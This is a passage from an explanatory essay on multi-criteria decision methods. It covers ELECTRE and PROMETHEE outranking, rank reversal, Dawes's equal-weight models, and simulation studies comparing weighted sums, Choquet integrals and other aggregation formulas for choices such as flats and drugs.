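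A kernel is a shortlist for closer study, and some of its members may be poor. It always includes any option that is incomparable with all the others, which is why it includes A. Merging cycles can discard a lot of information. For the cars at 0.60, it would make the slower Peugeot, which outranks almost every other car, equivalent to the Toyota, which outranks almost none. Adding G creates a cycle of B, C and G, and merging them returns B to the shortlist although B, C and their comparison haven't changed.

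### PROMETHEE II

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also compares options in pairs, but it has no veto and takes some account of the size of the differences. For each criterion, the analyst chooses a function that turns one option's lead over another into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. The weighted total of these degrees measures how strongly one option is preferred to the other.

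Suppose the degree rises in a straight line from 0 for no lead to 1 for a lead of 5 points or more. A leads B by 3 points each on price and commute, so the preference for A over B is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. B leads by 5 points on quiet, so the preference for B over A is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A is ahead by 0.28. PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow, which is an option's average lead over all the others, with deficits counted as negative.

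For the three original flats, the order is the same as in the weighted sum. It changes when a flat called H appears, next door to the office but expensive and noisy, with scores of (3, 10, 2):

| Flat | Net flow without H | Net flow with H |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| C | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| H | – | −0.19 |

Adding H moves C above B, even though H itself ranks last. Bouyssou and colleagues explain this by rewriting the net flow as a weighted sum with one term per criterion. The term for commute is the flat's average lead or deficit on commute against every other flat on the list, so the value of a given commute depends on what else is available. Before H was added, B's term for commute was 0.8 higher than C's. Both are far behind H on commute, but C's deficit of 7 points counts the same as a deficit of 5, so adding H narrows the gap to 0.6. C's advantage on price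 shrinks less, from 0.6 to 0.53.

Normalising scores against the available options causes similar reversals in weighted sums, but here the cause is the bend in the preference function. If full preference required a lead of 10 points, the function would be a straight line over the whole scale. PROMETHEE II would then rank the flats exactly as the weighted sum does, and no new flat could change the order of two others.

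Dejaegere, Boujelben and De Smet (2022) show that the net flow combines two methods, one that compares two options directly and another that compares them through all the rest. B beats C by 0.04 in the direct comparison, which counts twice in the gap between their net flows and gives B a lead of 0.08. Both do equally well against flat A, but C does 0.12 better than B against H, so C ranks higher overall. Dejaegere et al. conclude that this dependence on third options is inherent in the method.

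Such reversals happen only between options whose net flows are close. Dejaegere and De Smet (2022), in *A new threshold for the detection of possible rank reversal occurrences*, tightened the known limit on how close they must be. A clear winner is therefore fairly secure, but a close result is much less so, and somebody with an interest in it could add an option on purpose to change it. Roland, De Smet and Verly (2012) studied this kind of manipulation. De Smet has proposed ranking many random samples of the options and counting how often each option ranks above each of the others.

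Another remedy is to compare each flat with a fixed list of reference flats instead of with the other options. Each term then depends only on the flat's own score, so the method becomes an additive value function, and the reference list and the thresholds determine its curves.

PROMETHEE I, a more cautious version, separately averages how strongly an option is preferred to the others and how strongly they are preferred to it. It ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good on both averages. With H on the list, C is preferred to the others more strongly on average than B is (0.33 to 0.28), but the others are also preferred more strongly to C than to B (0.37 to 0.33). PROMETHEE I therefore treats B and C as incomparable.

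### Too many settings?

With three criteria, an ELECTRE method can need three weights, nine thresholds and a concordance level. Critics call these numbers arbitrary. Roy replies that a threshold of zero is also a choice, and usually a worse one, because it treats every €7 difference as real. Roy also denies that the numbers estimate anything, since the decision maker may be a ministry or a firm, or a person whose views on importance are vague and would change under close questioning. The analyst should give each setting a plausible range, try the combinations and report the conclusions that hold across them.

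For the first three flats, varying only the veto threshold gives:

| Shortfall that triggers a veto | Outranking relations | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | none | A, B and C |
| 4 or 5 | C over B | A and C |
| 6 | A over B, C over B | A and C |
| 7 or more | A over B, A over C, C over B | A |

A is always on the shortlist, and B is on it only if the renter is very quick to veto. The renter can learn this without setting an exact threshold. But a renter who is unsure of the threshold learns little else, because the result could be anything from a three-way shortlist to a clear win for A.

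Thresholds also produce sudden jumps. When Bouyssou and colleagues considered a veto of 1.5 seconds on acceleration, a car that took 30.4 seconds could not outrank one that took 28.9, but it could still outrank one that took 29. They compare the threshold to the 5 per cent level in statistical tests, which is also a convention, and advise checking whether small changes in the threshold affect the result. For Thierry's cars, adding vetoes made no dramatic difference.

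ELECTRE III smooths the jumps by giving each claim a degree of credibility between 0 and 1. It starts from the concordance index and reduces it when a criterion counts strongly against the claim. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that a claim with an index of 0.4 and no criterion against it gets the same credibility, 0.4, as a claim with an index of 0.8 and one criterion against it with strength 0.9. Another reasonable formula, which takes the lowest of the index and one minus the strength of each opposing criterion, gives the first claim 0.4 and the second 0.1. They object that the ELECTRE III formula multiplies and divides numbers that may only indicate an order. Roy and Bouyssou had already advised, in a 1993 book, treating one claim as more credible than another only if the degrees differ significantly, but it is hard to decide how large a difference is significant.

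### Options that cannot be compared

A renter who has to sign a lease may find it unhelpful to learn that A and B are incomparable. According to Bouyssou and colleagues, the options may be too different to compare, like a Rolls-Royce and a small cheap car, or there may be too little information to decide. In the second case, the renter can visit flat A at night to find out how bad the noise is.

Incomparability differs from indifference in how it responds to a small improvement. If two flats are equally good, taking £10 off the rent of one should make it the better choice, but if A and B are incomparable because of the noise, they remain so after the same reduction. A ranking should therefore put indifferent options close together, while incomparable ones may end up far apart.

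Defenders of outranking argue that a complete ranking often implies more certainty than anyone has. The weighted sum puts A 1.4 points ahead of B, but that lead assumes the renter would trade noise for money at a fixed rate across the whole scale. If the renter can give such a rate when asked, the weighted sum is better because outranking ignores that information. If not, the 1.4 points are an artefact of the formula and outranking is better.

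### When votes represent a preference

For years, the standard complaint about outranking methods was that they lacked an axiomatic basis. Theorists have since worked out what results the methods can produce and whose preferences they fit.

Bouyssou proved in *Outranking relations* that ELECTRE I, even without vetoes, can produce any pattern of verdicts among a set of options if there are enough criteria. For m options, m(m − 1) criteria are sufficient, which means 12 for four flats, and in most cases fewer are enough. Nothing in the method therefore prevents cycles or gaps, and any procedure for turning the verdicts into a shortlist or ranking must be able to handle every possible pattern.

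A second line of work starts from the preference. Bouyssou and colleagues call a preference a concordance relation if it depends only on which criteria favour each option, and if gaining supporters never hurts an option. Every rule that weighs votes without a veto fits this definition, including simple majority and strict priority. A preference is a concordance relation exactly when it meets the following conditions:

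- Any option is at least as good as itself.
- The person can put any two differences on a criterion in order of size, whatever the other scores are.
- Reversing two differences reverses their order. If a rise from 3 to 8 is a larger gain than a rise from 5 to 7, then a fall from 8 to 3 is a larger loss than a fall from 7 to 5.
- On each criterion, the person distinguishes at most three sizes of difference, which in practice are an advantage, no difference and a disadvantage.

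The last condition separates voting from adding. An additive value function can distinguish any number of sizes of difference, since each extra point on price makes a lead a little larger. Voting with a veto falls between the two, because it adds a very large advantage and a very large disadvantage to the three basic sizes.

An analyst can test the condition. Suppose the renter prefers C to B. The analyst cuts C's price lead from 2 points to 1 and asks again, then widens B's lead on commute from 3 points to 3.5. If the renter's choice never changes until a gap becomes intolerable, votes with a veto describe the preference well. If it changes gradually, with a larger lead on one criterion offsetting a larger deficit on another, an additive value function will represent the preference better.

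## How often the formula changes the decision

Some studies of how much the choice of formula matters test whether a weighted sum predicts a later outcome, such as a student's grades. Others examine whether it represents what a person values, which cannot be checked in the same way because nobody can look up which flat a renter ought to have preferred. The evidence that crude sums predict well is strong, but it does not directly support using scoring tables for decisions. A formula that predicts grades only has to get the order of most students roughly right, whereas the renter's formula has to put the right flat first.

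### Random weights against expert judges

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a fitted formula. The formula won or tied every time. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went further and asked how crude the formula could be. The evidence came from five data sets that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had compiled in 1974:

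- Diagnosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists predicted whether 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic, using eleven scores from a personality questionnaire.
- Grades, Illinois judges. Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others, using ten measures such as test scores and ratings by peers.
- Grades, Oregon judges. Forty-one students at the University of Oregon predicted the same grades.
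- Faculty ratings. An admissions committee at Oregon rated applicants, and the faculty rated them again after several years of study. The formulas used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.
- Ellipses. In a laboratory, people estimated the values that experimenters had given to ellipses on the basis of their size, shape and greyness.

The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

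| Data set | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

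Researchers fitted a weighted sum, called the model of the judge, to the judge's own predictions and then used it in the judge's place. It outperformed the judges in all five data sets. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, explains that this had once seemed to show that judges follow sound principles but apply them badly when tired or bored, whereas a model would apply them consistently.

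The results with random weights undermined that explanation. For each data set, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing only their signs so that every predictor counted in the right direction. On average, the random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than both.

Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four data sets that allow the comparison. The exception is the diagnosis data set, which had 861 patients for eleven scores. Fitted weights are unreliable in small samples, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal weights. The admissions result is less certain than the others because the committee's ratings were comparable for only 23 of the 111 students.

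### Why the weights matter so little

Averaging several weak predictors cancels some of their errors. If m standardised predictors each correlate r with the outcome and c with each other, their average correlates

mr / √(m + m(m − 1)c)

with the outcome. Four unrelated predictors that each correlate 0.3 with grades give an average that correlates 0.6. If they correlate 0.5 with each other, the average still correlates 0.38. The same reasoning explains why equal weights must beat the typical set of random weights, since the equal-weight formula is the average of all the random ones.

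Formulas with quite different weights also tend to agree with each other. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.5, the two formulas correlate 0.93. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because moderate departures from the best weights reduce accuracy only slightly. In Dawes's simplest example, a single predictor correlates 0.71 with the outcome. Predicting as if the correlation were 1.01 or 0.41 raises the squared error by only about a fifth.

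Even a formula with the wrong shape can predict well if each predictor points the same way whatever the others are. The experimenters valued each ellipse at ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its three features. The trade-off between any two features depends on the third, so no additive value function can represent this formula. Equal weights still correlated 0.97 with it. To see why, suppose that each feature takes the values 1 to 7, all combinations equally often, and write a, b and c for the differences from the middle value, 4. The formula becomes

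48 + 8(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ca).

The plain sum in the middle accounts for 94 per cent of the variance, which gives a correlation of 0.97.

Measurement error also makes linear formulas a better approximation to the best rule. Suppose a course should admit only people whose true ability reaches a pass mark on both of two tests. If the tests were perfect, adding the marks would be wrong. With imperfect tests, a candidate who barely passes both may have a true ability below the pass mark on either one, while a candidate who barely passes one and excels at the other is probably below the mark on at most one. A high mark on one test therefore makes up for a little doubt about the other. Dawes shows that as the error grows, the best boundary between accepting and rejecting changes from a right angle towards a straight line.

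An expert still has to pick the predictors. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' codes did. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that a good prediction takes only the right variables and the ability to add them up.

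### One good reason

Sometimes a single predictor does better than a weighted sum. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Weighted sums fitted to their judgements got 72 per cent, though when another researcher rescaled some very uneven ratios and reanalysed the data, most of the sums beat the officers. In other studies of the task, sums fitted to actual bankruptcies classified about 78 per cent of new cases correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80 per cent, and only 9 of the 43 officers beat it.

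Under the formula for averages, averaging three predictors that correlate 0.8 with each other improves on any one of them by only 7 per cent, so a single predictor that is better than the rest can beat the average. But the person deciding has to know in advance which predictor that is. Picking the best of five ratios after seeing which firms failed makes one-reason rules look better than they are.

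In investment, dividing money equally among assets is hard to beat, according to a 2009 study by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal that Harford (2026) describes in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. With 50 assets, an investor would need about five centuries of data before calculated weights reliably did better. Calculating those weights requires estimating how each of the 1,225 pairs of assets moves together. Harry Markowitz, who worked out how to calculate the ideal weights, split his own pension contributions equally between shares and bonds. Harford treats crude formulas as a strong baseline but does not claim that they are always best.

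Katsikopoulos, Durbach and Stewart (2018) review this research for decision analysts in *When should we use simple decision models?* Simple models need fewer numbers from the client and are easier to understand, which may increase trust and insight. Analysts have to weigh these benefits against any loss of performance. In prediction, that loss can be measured, and simple models often perform almost as well as complex ones or even better.

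### The Denver bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. The police argued that the old bullets too often failed to stop someone from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new ones caused far worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for its bullet.

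Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which criteria mattered, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those criteria, without being asked which one they preferred. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use, and was less likely to cause injury than either that bullet or the hollow-point bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

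Dawes uses the case to show that equal weights work, but it is a different kind of evidence from the grades and diagnoses. No later event could show that equal weights were correct, because they were a compromise between people who disagreed about how to weigh an officer's safety against a suspect's.

The winning bullet dominated the old one, so the case for replacing the old one did not depend on the weights. Any positive weights would have picked one of the eight undominated bullets, but the choice among those eight did depend on the weights, and equal weights favoured the side concerned about injury. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so putting a third of the weight on each criterion made avoiding injury count about twice as much as stopping power. A police chief who noticed this could have objected that the weights were not really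 equal.

### Lists where every option is a trade-off

The flat maximum disappears when the predictors are negatively correlated. X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, but only 0.50 when X and Y correlate −0.5. At −0.8, the two formulas are uncorrelated. Dawes notes that agreement between formulas depends on the predictors not being negatively correlated, and that predictors tend to become negatively correlated among students who have already been admitted, because a student who got in with poor test scores probably had excellent grades.

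Shortlists of options have the same problem. Once the dominated options are gone, any flat that is better than another on one criterion is worse on at least one other. To repeat the random-weights test on the three flats, we can draw weights for price, commute and quiet so that every combination adding up to 1 is equally likely. Flat A, which is cheap and noisy, scores highest in 53 per cent of draws, flat C in 35 per cent and flat B in 11 per cent. Dawes's random weights produced similar predictions, but random weights often change which flat is chosen.

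The ellipses illustrate the same thing. Across all combinations of three values from 1 to 7, the sum and the true formula correlate 0.97. But the sum ranks all combinations that add up to 12 equally, and none of these dominates another, while the true formula gives them scores from 39, for (7, 4, 1), to 48, for (4, 4, 4). A correlation across a whole population includes many comparisons in which one case is better on every criterion, and those need no formula.

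### A decision maker whose preferences are known

No one can observe a renter's true value function, so some researchers simulate one. Stewart (1996) simulated a decision maker choosing among undominated options, with long-run preferences that fitted an additive value function on an ideal set of criteria. A simulated analyst tried to recover those preferences despite realistic faults: missing criteria, overlapping criteria, and inconsistent answers to questions.

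Additive models recovered the true order well as long as the faults were moderate and the analyst put enough effort into the value functions, which describe how much an extra unit is worth at different levels. An earlier simulation, *Use of piecewise linear value functions in interactive multicriteria decision support* (1993), tested methods in which the computer asks for preferences in stages, and also stressed the need to model nonlinear value functions. A weighted sum of raw scores omits this modelling.

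Stewart identifies shifts in the decision maker's reference point as potentially one of the most sensitive areas. The reference point is the situation a person compares options with, and the wording of a question can change it. Suppose an analyst asks a renter how much extra rent they would pay to shorten their commute by 20 minutes, and they say £100 a month. If the analyst asks instead how much lower the rent would have to be for them to accept a commute 20 minutes longer, the renter may say £200, because the longer commute feels like a loss. The two answers imply different exchange rates between rent and commuting time. Unlike random inconsistency, this error does not average out when the analyst asks more questions of the same type.

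These results are encouraging for additive value functions, but the simulated preferences were themselves additive. The study measured how well analysts can recover additive preferences, so it can't show what happens when a client's criteria interact.

### How often the best option is out of reach

Lust instead assumed that the person's preferences follow a Choquet integral, the formula that gives a weight to every group of criteria. Lust drew Choquet integrals at random, with all possible capacities (sets of group weights) equally likely, and looked for the set of options for which the best option would most often be one that no weighted sum could have selected.

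With two criteria, the worst case for the weighted sum has three options. Two are specialists, with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third scores just under 0.5 on both criteria. Each specialist's Choquet total is the weight of its one good criterion, and the balanced option's total is always about 0.5. The balanced option therefore wins when both single weights are below 0.5. Each weight can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance is ½ × ½ = 0.25. For three criteria Lust calculated the maximum exactly, and for four or more estimated it from a million random draws:

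| Number of criteria | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability that no weighted sum can select the best option | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

These figures are upper limits for lists built to favour the Choquet integral, in which every supported option has a perfect score on one criterion and 0 on the rest. Lust then randomly generated lists with more supported options. With about 400 unsupported options, the probability fell from 0.25 to 0.2 for two criteria and from 0.42 to 0.3 for three. But with four or more criteria, adding a few supported options cut it by about half. With six criteria and 400 unsupported options, adding a seventh supported option cut it from 0.91 to 0.43.

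The drop is so large because the first six options are easy to beat. If no weights can select an option over six such specialists, that option must average less than 1/6 across the criteria. The rules for generating the seventh option allow it to score 0.4 on every criterion, which would make it a far better all-rounder than any of the 400. Real shortlists usually contain at least one reasonable all-rounder, so 0.98 is a poor guide to how often a weighted sum would fail on a real shortlist.

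The random preferences are also unusual, because drawing all 62 group weights for six criteria at random produces mostly strong and irregular interactions, which few clients are likely to have. And the test counts every case in which no linear weighting can select the best option, however good the nearest substitute is. In the two-criteria case, the balanced option only narrowly fails to be selectable, but whether that matters depends on the person. Choosing a specialist instead loses them 0.05 in value if each criterion alone has a weight of 0.45, but 0.4 if each has a weight of 0.1.

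### Which rankings each formula can reproduce

Meyer and Pirlot (2012), in *On the expressiveness of the additive value function and the Choquet integral models*, tested whether each formula could reproduce a whole ranking, not just its top option. They generated 4 to 10 options with random scores on 3 to 8 criteria, ranked the options at random, and had a computer check whether any settings of the formula gave the same ranking.

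Many random orders rank an option below one that it dominates, which rules out every formula. With ten options and three criteria, 95 per cent of them do. The table therefore gives each formula's success as a share of the orders that respect dominance, calculated from the published percentages:

| Formula | 4 options, 4 criteria | 6 options, 4 criteria | 10 options, 5 criteria | 10 options, 8 criteria |
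|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 69% | 24% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Choquet integral with interactions between pairs | 91% | 58% | 14% | 53% |
| Additive value function, three straight segments per criterion | 97% | 77% | 31% | 69% |
| Additive value function, any curves | 100% | 97% | 94% | 98% |

In this test, curving the scores helps far more than letting the criteria interact. In every set-up, fewer than 1 per cent of the orders fitted a Choquet integral but not an additive value function. However, the test applied the Choquet integral to raw scores, and Meyer and Pirlot point out that applying it to curved scores would make it more flexible than either of these models.

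The test also made interactions hard to find. An order reveals a violation of preferential independence only if the list happens to contain the right four options, such as the four jobs that differed in salary, city and nights at home. When the researchers planted four such options in each list, no additive value function could reproduce any of the orders. The Choquet integral with pairs can represent some interactions, but far from all. It reproduced 17 per cent of the orders with four options and eight criteria, but only 2 per cent of those with ten options and five criteria.

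A formula with free curves can reproduce 94 per cent of random orders, so it will also reproduce a client's mistakes. Meyer and Pirlot therefore suggest that a less flexible formula may be the better choice when the analyst has little information about the client's preferences. The weighted sum can reproduce only 0.5 per cent of random orders, so if it reproduces a carefully considered ranking of ten options, the match is very unlikely to be luck.

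### Four formulas for comparing drugs

Medicine regulators have to weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, and many analysts do so with a weighted sum. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared it with three alternatives:

- The product, which is the weighted geometric mean.
- A multilinear formula, which gives 0.2 of the weight to interaction terms.
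- The Scale Loss Score, which divides 1 by each score, raises the result to the power of the weight and adds up. Lower totals are better, and a score near 0 makes the total enormous.

They simulated trials of two drugs with 100 patients each. Each drug had some chance of helping a patient and some chance of harming one, and benefit and harm had equal weight. They paired nine versions of the first drug with 81 of the second, making 729 pairs, and ran 2,500 trials for each pair. A formula recommended a drug if, given the trial's data, it had more than an 80 per cent chance of scoring better than the other.

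All four formulas agreed when one drug was clearly more effective and less harmful. They disagreed when a drug had an extreme result. In one pair, drug 1 helps 10 per cent of patients and harms 10 per cent, while drug 2 helps 60 per cent and harms 70 per cent:

| Formula | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Trials in which the formula recommended drug 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.45 | 68% |
| Multilinear | 0.42 | 0.40 | 41% |
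| Product | 0.30 | 0.42 | never |
| Loss score (lower is better) | 4.22 | 3.12 | never |

Menzies and colleagues criticize the weighted sum because it usually recommends a drug that does almost nothing. They take it as a principle that nobody is interested in a drug with extremely low benefit, whatever its other merits. That seems right for a fatal disease, but a patient with a mild one might sensibly prefer a nearly useless drug to one that harms 70 per cent of those who take it. The simulation can show which formulas are consistent with the principle, but not whether the principle is right.

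Because the simulation uses only the order of the scores, all four formulas are additive value functions in this test and differ only in their curves. The loss score is a sum of one term per criterion, and the product ranks drugs by a sum of logarithms. With two criteria, the multilinear formula gives the same ranking as the product (x + 2)(y + 2), because 0.4x + 0.4y + 0.2xy equals 0.2(x + 2)(y + 2) − 0.8. An analyst who disagrees with the weighted sum's ranking can still add the scores but use a benefit curve that is steep near zero.

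Steeply curved formulas can fail to pick the better option when both options score badly on one criterion. Suppose two drugs each harm 90 per cent of patients, but one helps 90 per cent and the other 80 per cent. The first is better on any view. The weighted sum recommended it in 75 per cent of trials, the product in 27 per cent and the loss score in 23 per cent. The product and the loss score recommended the worse drug in 13 and 17 per cent of trials. The safety score is only 0.1, so a few more or fewer harmed patients in the trial change it by a third, which outweighs the difference in benefit in these formulas. The researchers reply that neither drug should be recommended.

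They also applied the formulas to a real trial of two antidepressants, venlafaxine and fluoxetine, against a placebo. More patients improved on the drugs, but more had nausea, insomnia and anxiety. The table gives the probability that fluoxetine scores better than the placebo:

| Weights | Weighted sum | Multilinear | Product | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all four criteria | 7% | 9% | 37% | 47% |
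| 0.58 on improvement | 67% | 66% | 80% | 81% |
| More on each side effect than on improvement | 2% | 3% | 19% | 30% |

Changing the formula matters here, but changing the weights matters more. With equal weights, the weighted sum clearly favours the placebo, while the loss score rates the two options about equally. Moving from equal weights to 0.58 on improvement raises the weighted sum's figure by 60 percentage points, whereas the largest gap between formulas under any set of weights is 40 points.

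The gap between formulas also depends on where the scale starts. The researchers gave an improvement rate of 20 per cent a score of 0, so the placebo's rate of 37 per cent scored only 0.28. The product and the loss score penalise such low scores heavily. With the average scores and equal weights, the placebo's geometric mean is 0.02 higher than fluoxetine's. If the scale started at an improvement rate of 0 per cent, the lead would be 0.06. This seemingly technical choice has a large effect on the result, as does the choice of minimum income in the Human Development Index.

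### What the results depend on

In all these studies, how often the formulas agree depends on the options. They usually agree when options that score well on one criterion tend to score well on the others, as with students' test scores and grades. They always agree when one option beats another on every criterion. They often disagree when each option is good at something different, especially if one has a score near the bottom of a scale.

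The researchers decided how common such options would be. Dawes used whole populations of patients and students, which include many easy comparisons. Lust and Stewart removed every dominated option. Menzies and colleagues spread their drugs evenly over every combination of benefit and harm, including drugs that no company would bring to trial. The rate of disagreement in each study therefore depends on the study's mix of options and can't be applied to a shortlist of five job candidates.

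The researchers also chose what counted as the right answer. Dawes used a recorded outcome, Stewart an additive value function, Lust a random Choquet integral, and Meyer and Pirlot a random order. None of the simulations used preferences taken from people making real choices. They show how often formulas can disagree for a given kind of preference, but finding out how many people have such preferences requires interviews, like those used to build the health indices.
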